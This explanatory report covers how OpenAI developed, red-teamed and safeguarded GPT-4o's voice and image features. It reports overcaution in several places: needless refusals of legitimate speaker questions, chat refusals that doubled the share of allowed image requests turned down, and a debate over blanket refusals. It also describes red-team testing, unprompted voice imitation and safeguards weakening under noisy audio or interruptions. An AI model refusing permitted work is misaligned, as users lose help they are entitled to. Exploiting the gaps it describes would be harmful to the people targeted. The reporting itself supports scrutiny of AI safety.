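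Treating names and places so differently is hard to justify by harm alone, since a stalker who learns which café a woman visits every morning doesn't need her name. The difference makes more sense as a response to biometric law, which covers faces but not places, although European law can still protect a person's location as personal data. A general ban on locating photographs would also block many harmless uses, such as finding out where an old holiday picture was taken.

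Web search makes a name more useful to someone with bad intentions. OpenAI tests its models on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. The o3 model answered 59% of them correctly without browsing and 96.6% with it. A user who has a name can therefore quickly find publicly available facts about that person, which is a good reason to keep the block on naming faces.

But a model can also help identify someone in a photo without recognising their face. Suppose someone uploads a picture of a speaker at a conference, with the event's name on a banner behind her. A model that can search the web could find the programme and narrow the possibilities to a few people. The original block concentrated on questions about identity and was not designed for a search in several steps, each of which looks harmless.

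OpenAI has a broader rule that might prevent such a search. Under it, ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks, should not do online research to find or infer personal data that people strongly expect to remain private. In OpenAI's tests, the agent correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. The rule could protect a home address as well as a name, but the model has to identify the user's purpose, and a stalker can ask "Where was this taken?" in the same words as a holidaymaker.

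A determined stalker may not need ChatGPT to recognise a face. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book about the face search company Clearview AI, told Understanding AI that good face recognition algorithms are now easy to get, and that Clearview's advantage was its database. Clearview agreed in a 2022 legal settlement to stop selling its technology to individual customers, but other start-ups had begun offering similar searches to the public. OpenAI's block keeps ChatGPT from becoming the easiest way to identify a stranger, but someone could still get a name from one of these start-ups and then ask ChatGPT about that person.

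## Why did Advanced Voice Mode arrive months after it was shown?

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's speech on 13 May 2024 and first let a small group of subscribers use it on 30 July, under the name Advanced Voice Mode to distinguish it from ChatGPT's older voice feature. Most paying subscribers waited until late September. OpenAI attributed the delay partly to safety and partly to unfinished work on the product.

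### From the demonstration to the first users

The demonstration was uneven. Fortune (2024) reported that the audio frequently cut out as OpenAI's researchers spoke, and that after coaching one of them through an algebra problem, the model remarked in a flirtatious-sounding voice, "Wow, that's quite the outfit you've got on." Axios (2024) reported that the model also sang, calmed a nervous user before a speech and gave dramatic story readings.

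OpenAI told Plus subscribers to expect the new voice mode in the coming weeks. In a notice in its iPhone app, which Willison copied out, OpenAI gave the same timing but promised only an alpha, an early test version.

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that it had "created new safety systems to provide guardrails on voice outputs". Its post *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (7 June 2024) describes that work as unfinished. The company was still looking for unforeseen risks, adapting safety systems designed for text and developing new classifiers. It also said it would restrict GPT-4o to preset voices. The post did not mention a delay.

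On 25 June, OpenAI postponed the alpha. It had planned to start with a small group of Plus subscribers in late June, but said it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch" in a statement reproduced in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed*. OpenAI roughly kept to that schedule, announcing the start of the alpha on 30 July in a post that ForkLog (2024) reproduced. It told the chosen subscribers by email and in the app.

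The first users of Advanced Voice Mode got fewer features than OpenAI had demonstrated in May. BNN Bloomberg (2024) had predicted in June that the first version would not be able to use the phone's camera to comment on a user's dance moves, because OpenAI was preparing video separately. OpenAI had also instructed the model not to sing.

OpenAI made the mode generally available to paying subscribers in late September 2024, and to those in the European Union in October. Developers got speech through the API on 1 October, before EU subscribers had it in ChatGPT. Video and screen sharing followed in December, seven months after the demonstration.

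### The dispute over the Sky voice

ChatGPT had offered a choice of synthetic voices since 2023, and OpenAI used one of them in the demonstration. A voice called Sky resembled the AI assistant Scarlett Johansson played in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson had refused to voice ChatGPT, and she accused OpenAI of copying her voice anyway. The company disabled Sky in May.

Altman denied that OpenAI had trained the voice on Johansson's. According to IBJ's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant, citing safety testing*, The Washington Post found that the company had hired a different actor. The Post relied on internal records and interviews with casting directors and the actor's agent.

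OpenAI did not mention the dispute when it postponed the alpha, and nothing in the published record shows that the dispute caused the delay. The company had other voices to use, and Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024) reported that the mode would reach subscribers without the Johansson soundalike.

The Sky episode exposes a gap in one of OpenAI's main safeguards. Preset voices stop users from making ChatGPT speak like a particular person, but they don't stop OpenAI from choosing a voice that sounds like someone. A program that checked whether the model was using the Sky voice would not have detected whether Sky itself sounded like a particular person.

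### OpenAI's reasons for the postponement

On 25 June OpenAI gave three reasons for needing more time:

- It was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content".
- It was improving the user experience.
- It was preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people while keeping the replies in real time.

OpenAI introduced the point about content with "for example", so there may have been other problems it didn't list. IBJ attributed the delay to safety testing, though it noted that OpenAI had given no specifics about the content it wanted the model to block. IBJ's headline didn't mention that two of the three reasons were about making the product work well.

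Limited server capacity was a real problem for voice mode. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o system card that the model answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as a person. People barely notice if a written answer takes an extra second to start, but the same pause makes a spoken conversation awkward, so OpenAI couldn't deal with busy servers by making everyone wait a little longer.

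The content problem and the user experience are the likelier causes of the extra month before the July alpha, because a shortage of servers for millions of users doesn't explain why OpenAI postponed a test with a small group. The shortage much better explains the gap between the alpha and the wider release in September.

The extra month did not completely fix the user experience. Advanced Voice Mode took silence to mean the user had finished, so it could mistake a short pause or background noise for the end of a turn and start talking at the wrong moment. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which promoted the replacement, described this fault two years later.

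The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had repeatedly delayed the voice feature because she thought it was not ready. In October 2024, Fortune reported that relentless pressure to introduce products such as GPT-4o was straining OpenAI's research and safety teams. Murati was often caught between the technical teams she oversaw and commercial teams eager to release.

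Murati's reported view is compatible with all three of OpenAI's reasons, because a voice product can be unready if it says the wrong things, keeps cutting out or needs more servers. Unlike OpenAI's statement, the Journal's account suggests that the timing depended on a senior executive's judgement, which could delay a launch more than once. OpenAI referred to a "high safety and reliability bar" but didn't define it, so outsiders can't check whether the voice mode had met it by 30 July.

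### Four rounds of outside testing

More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o in four phases between March and June 2024. They tried to get the model to produce illegal or violent content, impersonate people, identify speakers and spread false information, among other things.

| Phase | Testers | Version | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | One exchange |
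| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | One exchange or several |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Several exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Audio, video | Audio | Several exchanges in real time |

The four groups add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and held real-time conversations through the app only in the fourth, so they may have been late to discover problems caused by interruptions, street noise or a bad microphone.

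The fourth phase ended at about the time OpenAI had planned to begin the alpha, so keeping to the original date would have left almost no time to act on what the last 65 testers found. This makes the safety reason for the delay more believable, although scheduling the launch for the end of testing suggests OpenAI didn't expect to find much. OpenAI still tested the voice version for longer than the text version, whose final safety tests it had squeezed into about a week, according to the Washington Post.

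Testers in the fourth phase could also send video to the model, so by late June OpenAI had a version that accepted video inside its own app. It kept video from subscribers until December, but the feature may not have been ready for the public in June.

OpenAI turned the testers' discoveries into repeatable measurements. It also reused its written tests by having a computer voice read the questions to GPT-4o. This method suited a question about how much more light a telescope gathers than the pupil of an eye, but not one full of algebraic notation, which makes little sense when spoken.

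OpenAI had the test questions read aloud by Voice Engine, a model that can copy a person's voice and that the company was also withholding from the public. In most tests, OpenAI then graded only a transcript of GPT-4o's answer. This made it easier to run many tests, but a transcript doesn't record an angry tone, a change of voice or a sound effect. OpenAI acknowledged that computer-read questions also might not represent the varied intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real speech.

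### How GPT-4o came to copy a tester's voice

If users could give GPT-4o a voice to copy, someone with a recording of a company's finance director could call the accounts department in that voice and ask for a money transfer. OpenAI listed impersonation fraud and the spread of false information as the main dangers.

The model sometimes copied a voice without being asked. In a recording OpenAI published, it suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. The company linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible user messages, which occurred when someone coughed or used the model hands-free in a noisy car.

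OpenAI didn't fully explain why a cough has this effect, but the model's design suggests an answer. The same neural network takes in the user's voice and produces the reply by predicting what comes next. In a normal conversation, the next sound after the user stops is the assistant's answer. If the user's turn is cut short or garbled, the model may continue that turn instead of answering, and produce what the user might have said next, in the user's voice.

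OpenAI could not just remove the model's ability to copy voices, because Advanced Voice Mode depended on it. Before each conversation, the system gives the model a sample of the chosen preset voice. In the later stages of training, OpenAI had the model learn from example answers spoken in the sample's voice. The model therefore speaks in a preset voice by imitating a recording, and OpenAI withheld the option for users to supply a different one.

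Training made the model keep to the voice sample most of the time. For the remaining cases, OpenAI relied on the output classifier, which ends the conversation when it detects the wrong voice. The classifier must have some audio to compare, so a user might still hear a fragment of that voice.

### What a precision of 0.96 means

OpenAI published the classifier's recall, which is the share of real voice changes it detects, and its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct. The company measured both over whole conversations.

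| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

In the test, about 4 of every 100 English conversations that the classifier blocked were false alarms, in which the voice had not really changed. In other languages, the figure was about 5 in 100.

The scores don't show how often the classifier interrupts someone whose conversation is perfectly normal, because that depends on how common voice changes were in the test. Suppose OpenAI tested 960 conversations with a voice change and 1,000 without one:

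- Conversations with a voice change that the classifier blocks, at a recall of 1.0: 960.
- Normal conversations it blocks, at a precision of 0.96: 40, since 960 ÷ (960 + 40) = 0.96.
- Share of normal conversations it blocks: 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%.

Now suppose the voice changes in only one everyday conversation out of 10,000. In a million conversations, the classifier would correctly stop 100 and wrongly stop about 40,000. But the published score would also fit only about 4 false alarms per 100 correct blocks if OpenAI had measured the classifier's precision on ordinary conversations, with voice changes just as rare.

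OpenAI's test material included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of real people. Voice changes were therefore probably much more common in the test than in everyday use, so precision in everyday use would be lower than 0.96. The company also acknowledged that its system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. Precision is almost the same for English and other languages, so it's a poor measure of that problem.

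OpenAI wrote that the system caught 100% of "meaningful" deviations from the chosen voice, but it didn't say how large a deviation had to be to count as meaningful or how many examples it tested. If it had tested 300 and missed none, the real failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even so, missing 1% of an already rare fault would be a strong result, and voice copying looks like the risk OpenAI controlled best.

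### Identifying speakers and judging their traits

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to say who is speaking in a recording. It cited the privacy of ordinary people and the risk of surveillance. Legal risk may also have played a part, since Illinois's biometric privacy law covers voiceprints, but OpenAI didn't say so.

The rule has an exception for famous quotations. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln, because the words are enough to identify him. It should refuse to name a celebrity who reads out an ordinary sentence, because it could identify the speaker only by voice.

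An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and OpenAI's training raised that to 98% in the launched version. The training also raised the share of legitimate questions the model answered from 70% to 83%, but the launched version still needlessly refused about one in six.

OpenAI wanted the model to refuse questions about traits that a listener can't determine from a speaker's voice, such as intelligence, religion, occupation or criminal history. For accent and nationality, which a listener might reasonably work out, it wanted a cautious answer such as "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

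This was looser than OpenAI's approach to photographs the year before, when it trained GPT-4 to refuse most questions about sensitive traits. The share of correct responses rose from 60% in the early version to 84% in the launched one. OpenAI combined both kinds of question in that score, so it isn't clear whether the remaining 16% were mostly harmless refusals to discuss an accent or guesses about how clever someone was, which would be much worse.

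OpenAI also checked whether the model treated speakers differently according to their accents. It compared three of its preset voices with 27 recordings of English speakers from many countries. The model did slightly worse on the human voices in tests of knowledge and common sense, but OpenAI did not consider the difference significant. The comparison covered only English. The outside testers heard the model speak other languages with a non-native accent.

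### Singing, noise and interruptions

Singing was one of the attractions of the May demonstration, but a model that sings on request may reproduce a copyrighted song. OpenAI built filters to detect and block music in the model's output, and for the alpha it also instructed the model not to sing at all. This ruled out harmless uses too, such as singing "Happy Birthday" to a child.

For violent, erotic and illegal content, OpenAI relied heavily on work it had already done for text. It found that the model's trained refusals carried over well to speech. A separate program also checked transcripts and blocked the worst material. In OpenAI's tests, the model almost always avoided unsafe answers, scoring 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio. The program that screened requests for erotic and violent speech was not designed to handle screams, moans or gunshots, although OpenAI had some evidence that the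 model tended to refuse sound effects anyway.

These results make the 25 June statement harder to interpret, because if refusals carried over so well from text, it isn't obvious which content the model still needed to learn to refuse. Speaker identification and sensitive traits are good candidates, since OpenAI reported large improvements in both between the early and launched versions. But it didn't date the early version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came in the extra month.

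More worryingly, OpenAI says in the system card that it saw signs of the safeguards weakening in everyday conditions, such as when the incoming audio was of low quality or contained echoes or background noise, or when someone interrupted the model, deliberately or by accident. The company called this evidence anecdotal and gave no figures.

People use phones in kitchens, in cars and on trains, so poor sound is normal. OpenAI also advertised on 30 July that users could interrupt at any time. The high scores came largely from clean audio of questions read by a computer, so they don't measure how the safeguards performed in a noisy room with a user who interrupts. OpenAI released the alpha even though it listed this among the problems for which its remedies were new or still in development.

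Outside testers also got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud. They worried that an emotional voice would make these more convincing, although OpenAI's persuasion study rated the voice version low risk. Some early users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but said it would study them further.

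Later tests make the safeguards look weaker. OpenAI compared Advanced Voice Mode with its 2026 successor on prompts designed to get past the safeguards. The older product flagged 72% of those about self-harm and 57% of those about mental health, while the new one flagged 98% and 84%, according to The Batch's *AI Overviews Land Google In Hot Water*. By then, OpenAI had used what it learned from Advanced Voice Mode to develop tests specifically for speech. The 2024 and 2026 scores come from different tests, so they don't show that the older product got worse, but they do suggest that its near-perfect 2024 results were partly due to easier questions.

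### What happened to voice cloning

Advanced Voice Mode launched without the ability to speak in a voice of the user's choice. OpenAI had been developing that ability separately since late 2022, in a model called Voice Engine. The model needs a 15-second recording of a person and the text to be spoken. It starts with random noise and refines it step by step into speech that resembles how the recorded person would say the text.

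OpenAI used Voice Engine in its own products before it let anyone else clone a voice with it. The model powered ChatGPT's first voice feature in September 2023 and six preset voices for developers that November. Late that year OpenAI also began private tests with a few partners. In one, doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Another partner, HeyGen, used the model to translate videos while keeping the original speaker's voice.

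On 29 March 2024, OpenAI described this work in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* and announced that it would not release the model widely for the time being. It said the risks of imitation were especially serious in an election year. It also urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, since a cloned voice could pass the check.

OpenAI wanted a wide release to come with a way to verify that the original speaker was knowingly contributing the voice, and a "no-go voice list" to prevent copies that sounded too much like prominent people. These conditions were clearer than any it set for naming faces, where it had only hoped to lift the restriction someday.

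OpenAI partly lifted the restriction on cloning in December 2025, 21 months after the preview, when it began offering custom voices to eligible customers. A company must still apply through the sales team, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. It must then submit two recordings of the same person, one reading a fixed consent sentence, available in 16 languages, and the other a voice sample of up to 60 seconds. The request fails if the speaker departs from the consent sentence. Each customer can create at most 20 custom voices.

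The consent recording largely meets OpenAI's first condition from 2024. But someone could fake the sentence with another company's cloning tool, which may be one reason OpenAI still chooses its customers. The documentation bans impersonation but doesn't describe a no-go list, so it's unclear whether OpenAI ever built one.

Customers who create a voice from a written description don't have to provide a recording or a consent sentence. OpenAI forbids children's voices and descriptions that ask for a named person or a fictional character. A customer could still describe an actor's pitch, accent and huskiness without naming the actor. The result would be much less exact than a clone, but it could start the same kind of argument as the Sky voice did.

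### GPT-Live and the features still missing

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began replacing Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live, two models that can listen and speak at the same time. They decide many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, and they pass difficult questions to a more capable model in the background. OpenAI again launched in ChatGPT first and promised developers access "soon".

Developers got access to GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two models, on 10 September, nine weeks after the launch, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). It costs five cents a minute, plus the charge for the background model. Reports from July that GPT-Live has no developer API are out of date.

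ChatGPT users can choose among nine preset voices, and OpenAI says it has safeguards to prevent the models from imitating real people. To help trace synthetic speech, it has also included a hidden watermark in supported GPT-Live audio since 31 July. OpenAI's public verification tool can detect the watermark.

GPT-Live also launched in ChatGPT without live video or screen sharing, and the developer version accepts only audio and text, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. OpenAI plans to remove Advanced Voice Mode from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December 2026, but video and screen sharing will continue to run on it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). OpenAI has given no date for adding either feature to GPT-Live.

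## Why did GPT-4o's own image output take ten months to arrive?

OpenAI published pictures made by GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 but did not let ChatGPT users make their own until 25 March 2025, nearly eight months after the first subscribers got the new voice mode. It never gave a safety reason specific to images for the delay. The evidence suggests that the pictures were not yet good enough, although unfinished safeguards and a shortage of computing power may also have contributed.

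### What OpenAI showed in May 2024

One set of sample pictures in the May announcement showed a robot typing a diary. The first prompt was for a view through the robot's eyes, with text that was "large, legible and clear". The second was for the page to move up and gain another entry, and the last was for the robot to tear the sheet in two. To do this well, a model has to spell correctly and keep the scene consistent from one picture to the next.

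OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's "text and image capabilities" were starting to roll out in ChatGPT that day. This meant that users could show pictures to the model, but the phrase was easy to misread because the same page displayed pictures the model had made.

OpenAI still had to work on infrastructure, safety and "usability via post-training" before releasing speech and images. Post-training comes after the main training run, so the model itself still needed work, as did the servers and the app. The only new risks OpenAI singled out were from audio, and its only example of a planned limit was restricting speech to preset voices.

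### How native image output works

ChatGPT users could already ask for pictures in May 2024, but a separate program, DALL·E 3, made them. GPT-4o rewrote the user's request as a more detailed prompt and passed it on, according to *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* (Lambert, 2025). DALL·E 3 worked from that text alone, so it could not use a photograph the user had uploaded. Faults were also hard to trace. If a user asked for a room without an elephant and got an elephant, either program might have caused the error.

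DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. GPT-4o makes a picture much as it writes a sentence, by predicting each piece from the pieces before it. According to Heinzman (2025), it works from top to bottom and side to side, which is slower than diffusion but much better for producing legible text.

The Swedish version of the launch post, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar bildgenerering med 4o*, includes a sample picture of a woman writing this idea on a whiteboard as p(text, pixels, sound). The expression stands for the probability of a particular combination of words, picture elements and sounds. A model can handle such a combination by treating it as one long sequence of pieces, x₁ to xₙ:

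p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one piece given everything before it. The user's words, an uploaded photograph and any earlier pictures in the conversation come before the new picture in the sequence, so the model can use all of them. This is how the robot could have the same diary from one picture to the next.

Lambert's best guess was that GPT-4o makes a rough version of the picture and a diffusion model then finishes it. OpenAI had used a language model to make images before. Its first DALL·E was a modified version of GPT-3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT’s image generation capabilities* (2025).

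### Safety, quality or computing power?

By mid-2024, 65 outside testers had tried a version of GPT-4o that produced pictures. A launch-day report, reposted by BusinessGhana as *ChatGPT's image generation feature gets an upgrade*, was therefore wrong that the model could previously generate and edit only text. That limit applied only to what the public could use. The testers' version may still have been much worse than the one OpenAI released, since OpenAI kept updating the model under the same name.

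OpenAI published little about what those testers found. Its August 2024 system card focused on speech and, for images, mainly described the training data. OpenAI had filtered out explicit images and removed those whose owners had asked it not to use them, along with any copies it could match.

Executives said little more in public. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in October 2024, a user complained that DALL·E 3 was "kind of outdated", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA*. Altman replied that the next update would be "worth the wait" but that OpenAI had no release plan yet. In a second session in January 2025, Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, also promised that the new model would be "worth the wait", as McKay reported in *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*. Weil said the company was working on a model that used GPT-4o's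 image generation but gave no clear timeline, according to the headset maker VIVE.

In the October session, Weil mentioned safety when asked why OpenAI was delaying Sora, its video generator. Weil wrote that the company needed to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right" and find more computing power, NBC Los Angeles reported. Impersonation is a danger with still pictures too, so OpenAI may well have had the same worry about GPT-4o, though it didn't say so.

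Some indirect evidence suggests that safety work took time. OpenAI based its program for detecting children in uploaded photographs on one it had made for Sora, which it released in December 2024. Another safeguard was a reasoning model trained on the company's content rules, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in September 2024. These safeguards were therefore probably not ready in May 2024. But OpenAI could have released the feature earlier with cruder rules, as it had with DALL·E 2, when it stopped customers from uploading faces to edit.

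The case for quality is stronger because it comes from Gabriel Goh, who led the project. He told The Wall Street Journal about human trainers who had marked typos and badly drawn hands and faces in AI-generated images. ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the newspaper called the improved model "the result of a year-long effort". A year of such work would cover the whole gap between the demonstration and the release. This explanation also matches OpenAI's own accounts. The company wrote in May 2024 that usability depended on post-training, and its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) credits "aggressive post-training" for the result.

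Spelling words correctly in images was probably one of the harder problems. A commentator quoted by MIT Technology Review (2025) thought the solution had likely required millions of images showing text at many angles. Willison (2025) reports in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that the model still garbled the words on his T-shirt when he asked it to turn a photograph into a selfie with a bear.

Computing power was scarce throughout the period. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*, Altman wrote in October 2024 that OpenAI faced "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about how to divide it among projects. He was answering a question about other products, including GPT-5 and video for the voice mode. GPT-4o also often took up to a minute to make each picture. Still, a shortage of servers better explains a small launch than no launch, because OpenAI could have started with subscribers on its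 $200 Pro plan, as it did with deep research in February 2025.

Five days after the release, Lambert wrote that there were "no clear signs of why this took so long". He noted that the makers of Chameleon, another model trained on both text and images, had also held back image generation, by removing the weights needed for it before they released the model. This was more thorough than OpenAI's method because users who download Chameleon can't simply switch the feature back on.

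### The safeguards at launch

OpenAI published its account of the risks on the day of the release, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Its worries came from the same abilities that made the feature useful. A model that can edit photographs can alter a picture of a real person to humiliate them, and one that can draw a labelled diagram can illustrate how to make a weapon. The company checked each request at several points:

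1. The chat model could refuse to start the image generator at all.
2. If it did start the generator, classifiers checked the text and any uploaded images, and could block the request before the model drew anything.
3. Once the picture was finished, more classifiers and the reasoning model checked it against OpenAI's rules. If it failed, the user never saw it.
4. Each picture that passed carried C2PA metadata, a standard kind of hidden label recording where a file came from.

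People can remove such a label, for instance by taking a screenshot. OpenAI also built an internal search tool to help check whether a picture came from its products.

Children had the strictest protection. Users could ask for a realistic picture of an imaginary child but could not edit an uploaded photograph of a real one. OpenAI said it would consider allowing such edits later. It also compared uploads with known child sexual abuse material, reported confirmed matches and banned the accounts responsible. OpenAI applied tighter rules to ChatGPT users it believed were under 18.

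To enforce the ban on editing, the system had to tell children from adults. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it correctly labelled 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children, but only 80% of the pictures it labelled as children really were. The rough numbers are:

- Pictures of children it labelled correctly: 1,113 × 0.97 ≈ 1,080.
- Pictures of children it missed: 1,113 − 1,080 = 33.
- Pictures it labelled as children altogether: 1,080 ÷ 0.80 = 1,350.
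- Pictures it wrongly labelled as children: 1,350 − 1,080 = 270.

OpenAI deliberately set the program to treat people as children when their age was in doubt, so young-looking adults might be unable to edit their own photographs.

GPT-4o could imitate some living artists when a prompt named them, but when OpenAI released the image feature, it blocked such requests while it learned how creative people used the tool. It called this "a conservative approach", the same phrase it had used in 2023 for refusing to guess people's personalities from their photographs.

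OpenAI loosened its restrictions on pictures of public figures. It had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any public figure, but GPT-4o could depict adult public figures who hadn't opted out, subject to rules on content such as violence, hateful imagery and sexual material. OpenAI still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors.

### What the tests found

OpenAI measured how often its system produced pictures that broke the rules and how often it refused requests that the rules allowed. It tested the system first with only the checks on prompts and finished pictures, then with the chat model's refusals added.

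| Test material | Rule-breaking output, without chat refusals | With chat refusals | Allowed requests refused, without chat refusals | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Conversations written by a program | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts based on real-world use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the outside testers' conversations, the chat model's refusals cut the failure rate by about a third but more than doubled the share of legitimate requests that the system turned down. That could be worth it if the refusals prevented even a few sexual images of real people, but not if they prevented only a few mildly gory cartoons. OpenAI published results by category but not by severity.

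The system had the most trouble with violent, abusive and hateful imagery. In the outside testers' conversations, it let through 4.8% of rule-breaking output of this kind and refused 20.5% of allowed requests, compared with 2.1% and 11.6% for erotic content. This is unsurprising, because a swastika can appear in either propaganda or a history lesson.

The highest failure rates in the table, 7.1% without chat refusals and 6.8% with them, come from the prompts meant to resemble real use. OpenAI chose these prompts from its safety categories, so they probably included a far larger share of risky requests than ordinary traffic does. The rates therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT's pictures broke the rules in ordinary use. OpenAI didn't explain why the system did worse on these prompts than on deliberate attacks.

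For instructions on illicit activities, OpenAI reported that the system avoided unsafe output at a rate of 0.999. That score came from only 25 examples from outside testers, which is too few to support such a precise figure. Counting passes and failures could give 1.0 or 0.96, but not 0.999, so the automated grader may have given partial marks, or OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs.

OpenAI also released the feature with biases it had measured but not solved. When a prompt for a picture of one person didn't specify gender or race, 79% of the people GPT-4o drew were male and 67% were white, compared with 86% and 90% for DALL·E 3. OpenAI treated this as progress and promised more work.

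OpenAI did not run new tests under its Preparedness Framework for the launch. It wrote that the feature needed none beyond those it had already done for GPT-4o.

### Jang's case for looser rules

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the new rules that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

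Jang argued that a company's employees shouldn't decide what others may create, because they can't foresee most of what people will do with a new tool. In her view, they can easily imagine the worst uses, but no one notices the jokes, lessons and inventions that a ban prevents. She thought it was a mistake to allow small everyday pleasures, such as memes, only if their value outweighed hypothetical disasters.

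Jang also thought that refusals could offend. An earlier version of the model had refused requests to make someone's eyes look more Asian or to make a person heavier, which implied something was wrong with looking that way. On hate symbols, she argued that a complete ban would also prevent educational uses, and said OpenAI was working on better ways to detect harmful uses. She made an exception for minors, where the company chose to "play it safe".

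OpenAI's own tests give this argument some support, since the system still refused many legitimate requests. Jang also credited "more precise technical levers" with making looser rules possible. She didn't link them to the delay, but if OpenAI spent part of the ten months building them, safety work may have both lengthened the wait and allowed a more permissive product.

The case against the change is strongest for pictures of real people. Jang presented the opt-out list as a way to avoid deciding who is "important enough" for protection. But an opt-out requires the person in the picture to know about the list and act before someone makes the image. A private person whose former partner uploads a photograph is unlikely to have done either. One reader reasonably asked Jang about opt-outs for "normal" figures. OpenAI acknowledged in the addendum that users might find ways to bully someone that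 only the victim would recognise. A classifier is unlikely to catch that kind of bullying.

In 2023 OpenAI considered a similar opt-out for naming celebrities in photographs, but launched with a general refusal instead. It accepted the risk for image generation. Biometric privacy law may explain part of the difference, because recognising a stranger's face raises legal questions that drawing a famous politician from a text prompt does not.

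Critics could also doubt OpenAI's motive. The Decoder pointed out that competitors such as Elon Musk's xAI imposed fewer restrictions, which might have pressured OpenAI to keep pace. Jang didn't mention competitors. She expected some people to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and thought that conclusion was unfair to the research and debate behind the rules. A company may have good arguments for a change that also helps it commercially.

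The new approach did not cover everything GPT-4o could do. Lambert observed that ChatGPT was far more permissive with images than with audio, and that it still wouldn't sing.

### The first weeks

OpenAI's launch post listed free users among those getting the feature from 25 March. A spokesperson told The Verge that free users would have the same usage limit as with DALL·E but gave no specific number, Robison reported in *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*. Demand quickly exceeded what OpenAI had planned for. Altman announced that free access was "going to be delayed for a while", Heinzman reported.

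Many users spent the first days turning their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI's refusal to imitate the style of a living artist did not extend to studios, even though Hayao Miyazaki, the director most closely associated with Ghibli's style, was alive. Learn Prompting's *OpenAI's New Image Generation Model* asked when inspiration becomes copying, and whether artists should have more say in how AI learns from their work.

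The same newsletter reported that OpenAI had extended the feature to free users and that ChatGPT had gained a million users in a single hour. Altman warned that capacity problems from the surge in use would delay OpenAI's other products, according to eDiscovery Today's *Capacity Issues* (2025), which also described a very long wait for a picture that morning.

These problems make the computing explanation for the ten-month wait more plausible, because they show that serving pictures to everyone was hard even in March 2025. But Altman's surprise announcement suggests that OpenAI had not expected this much demand, so fear of it can't have been the main reason for waiting.

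Developers waited longer than ChatGPT users, with OpenAI promising them access within "the next few weeks". In Alex's thread on the company's forum, *Timeline for generating images with GPT‑4o via the API?*, a user who made music videos asked whether there was a waiting list. Another was surprised that the API lacked something ChatGPT already had. OpenAI opened access on 23 April, 29 days after the ChatGPT launch, through a model called gpt-image-1.

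### Safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o's image generator with newer models. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, covers two of them, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and warns that their greater realism could make fake political or sexual images of real people more convincing.

The checks run in much the same order as in 2025. The system can refuse a request before it reaches the image model, block the text or uploaded images, or block the finished picture. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a language model now does the first check instead of the classifiers used in the previous version. A safety reasoning model does the later checks, which also cover combinations of a photograph and an instruction that seem harmless separately.

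OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Sunburst showed the user an unsafe picture in 1.09% of cases, Flare in 1.41% and Images 2.0 in 1.64%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The rates can't be compared with the 2025 failure rates because OpenAI used different prompts and definitions.

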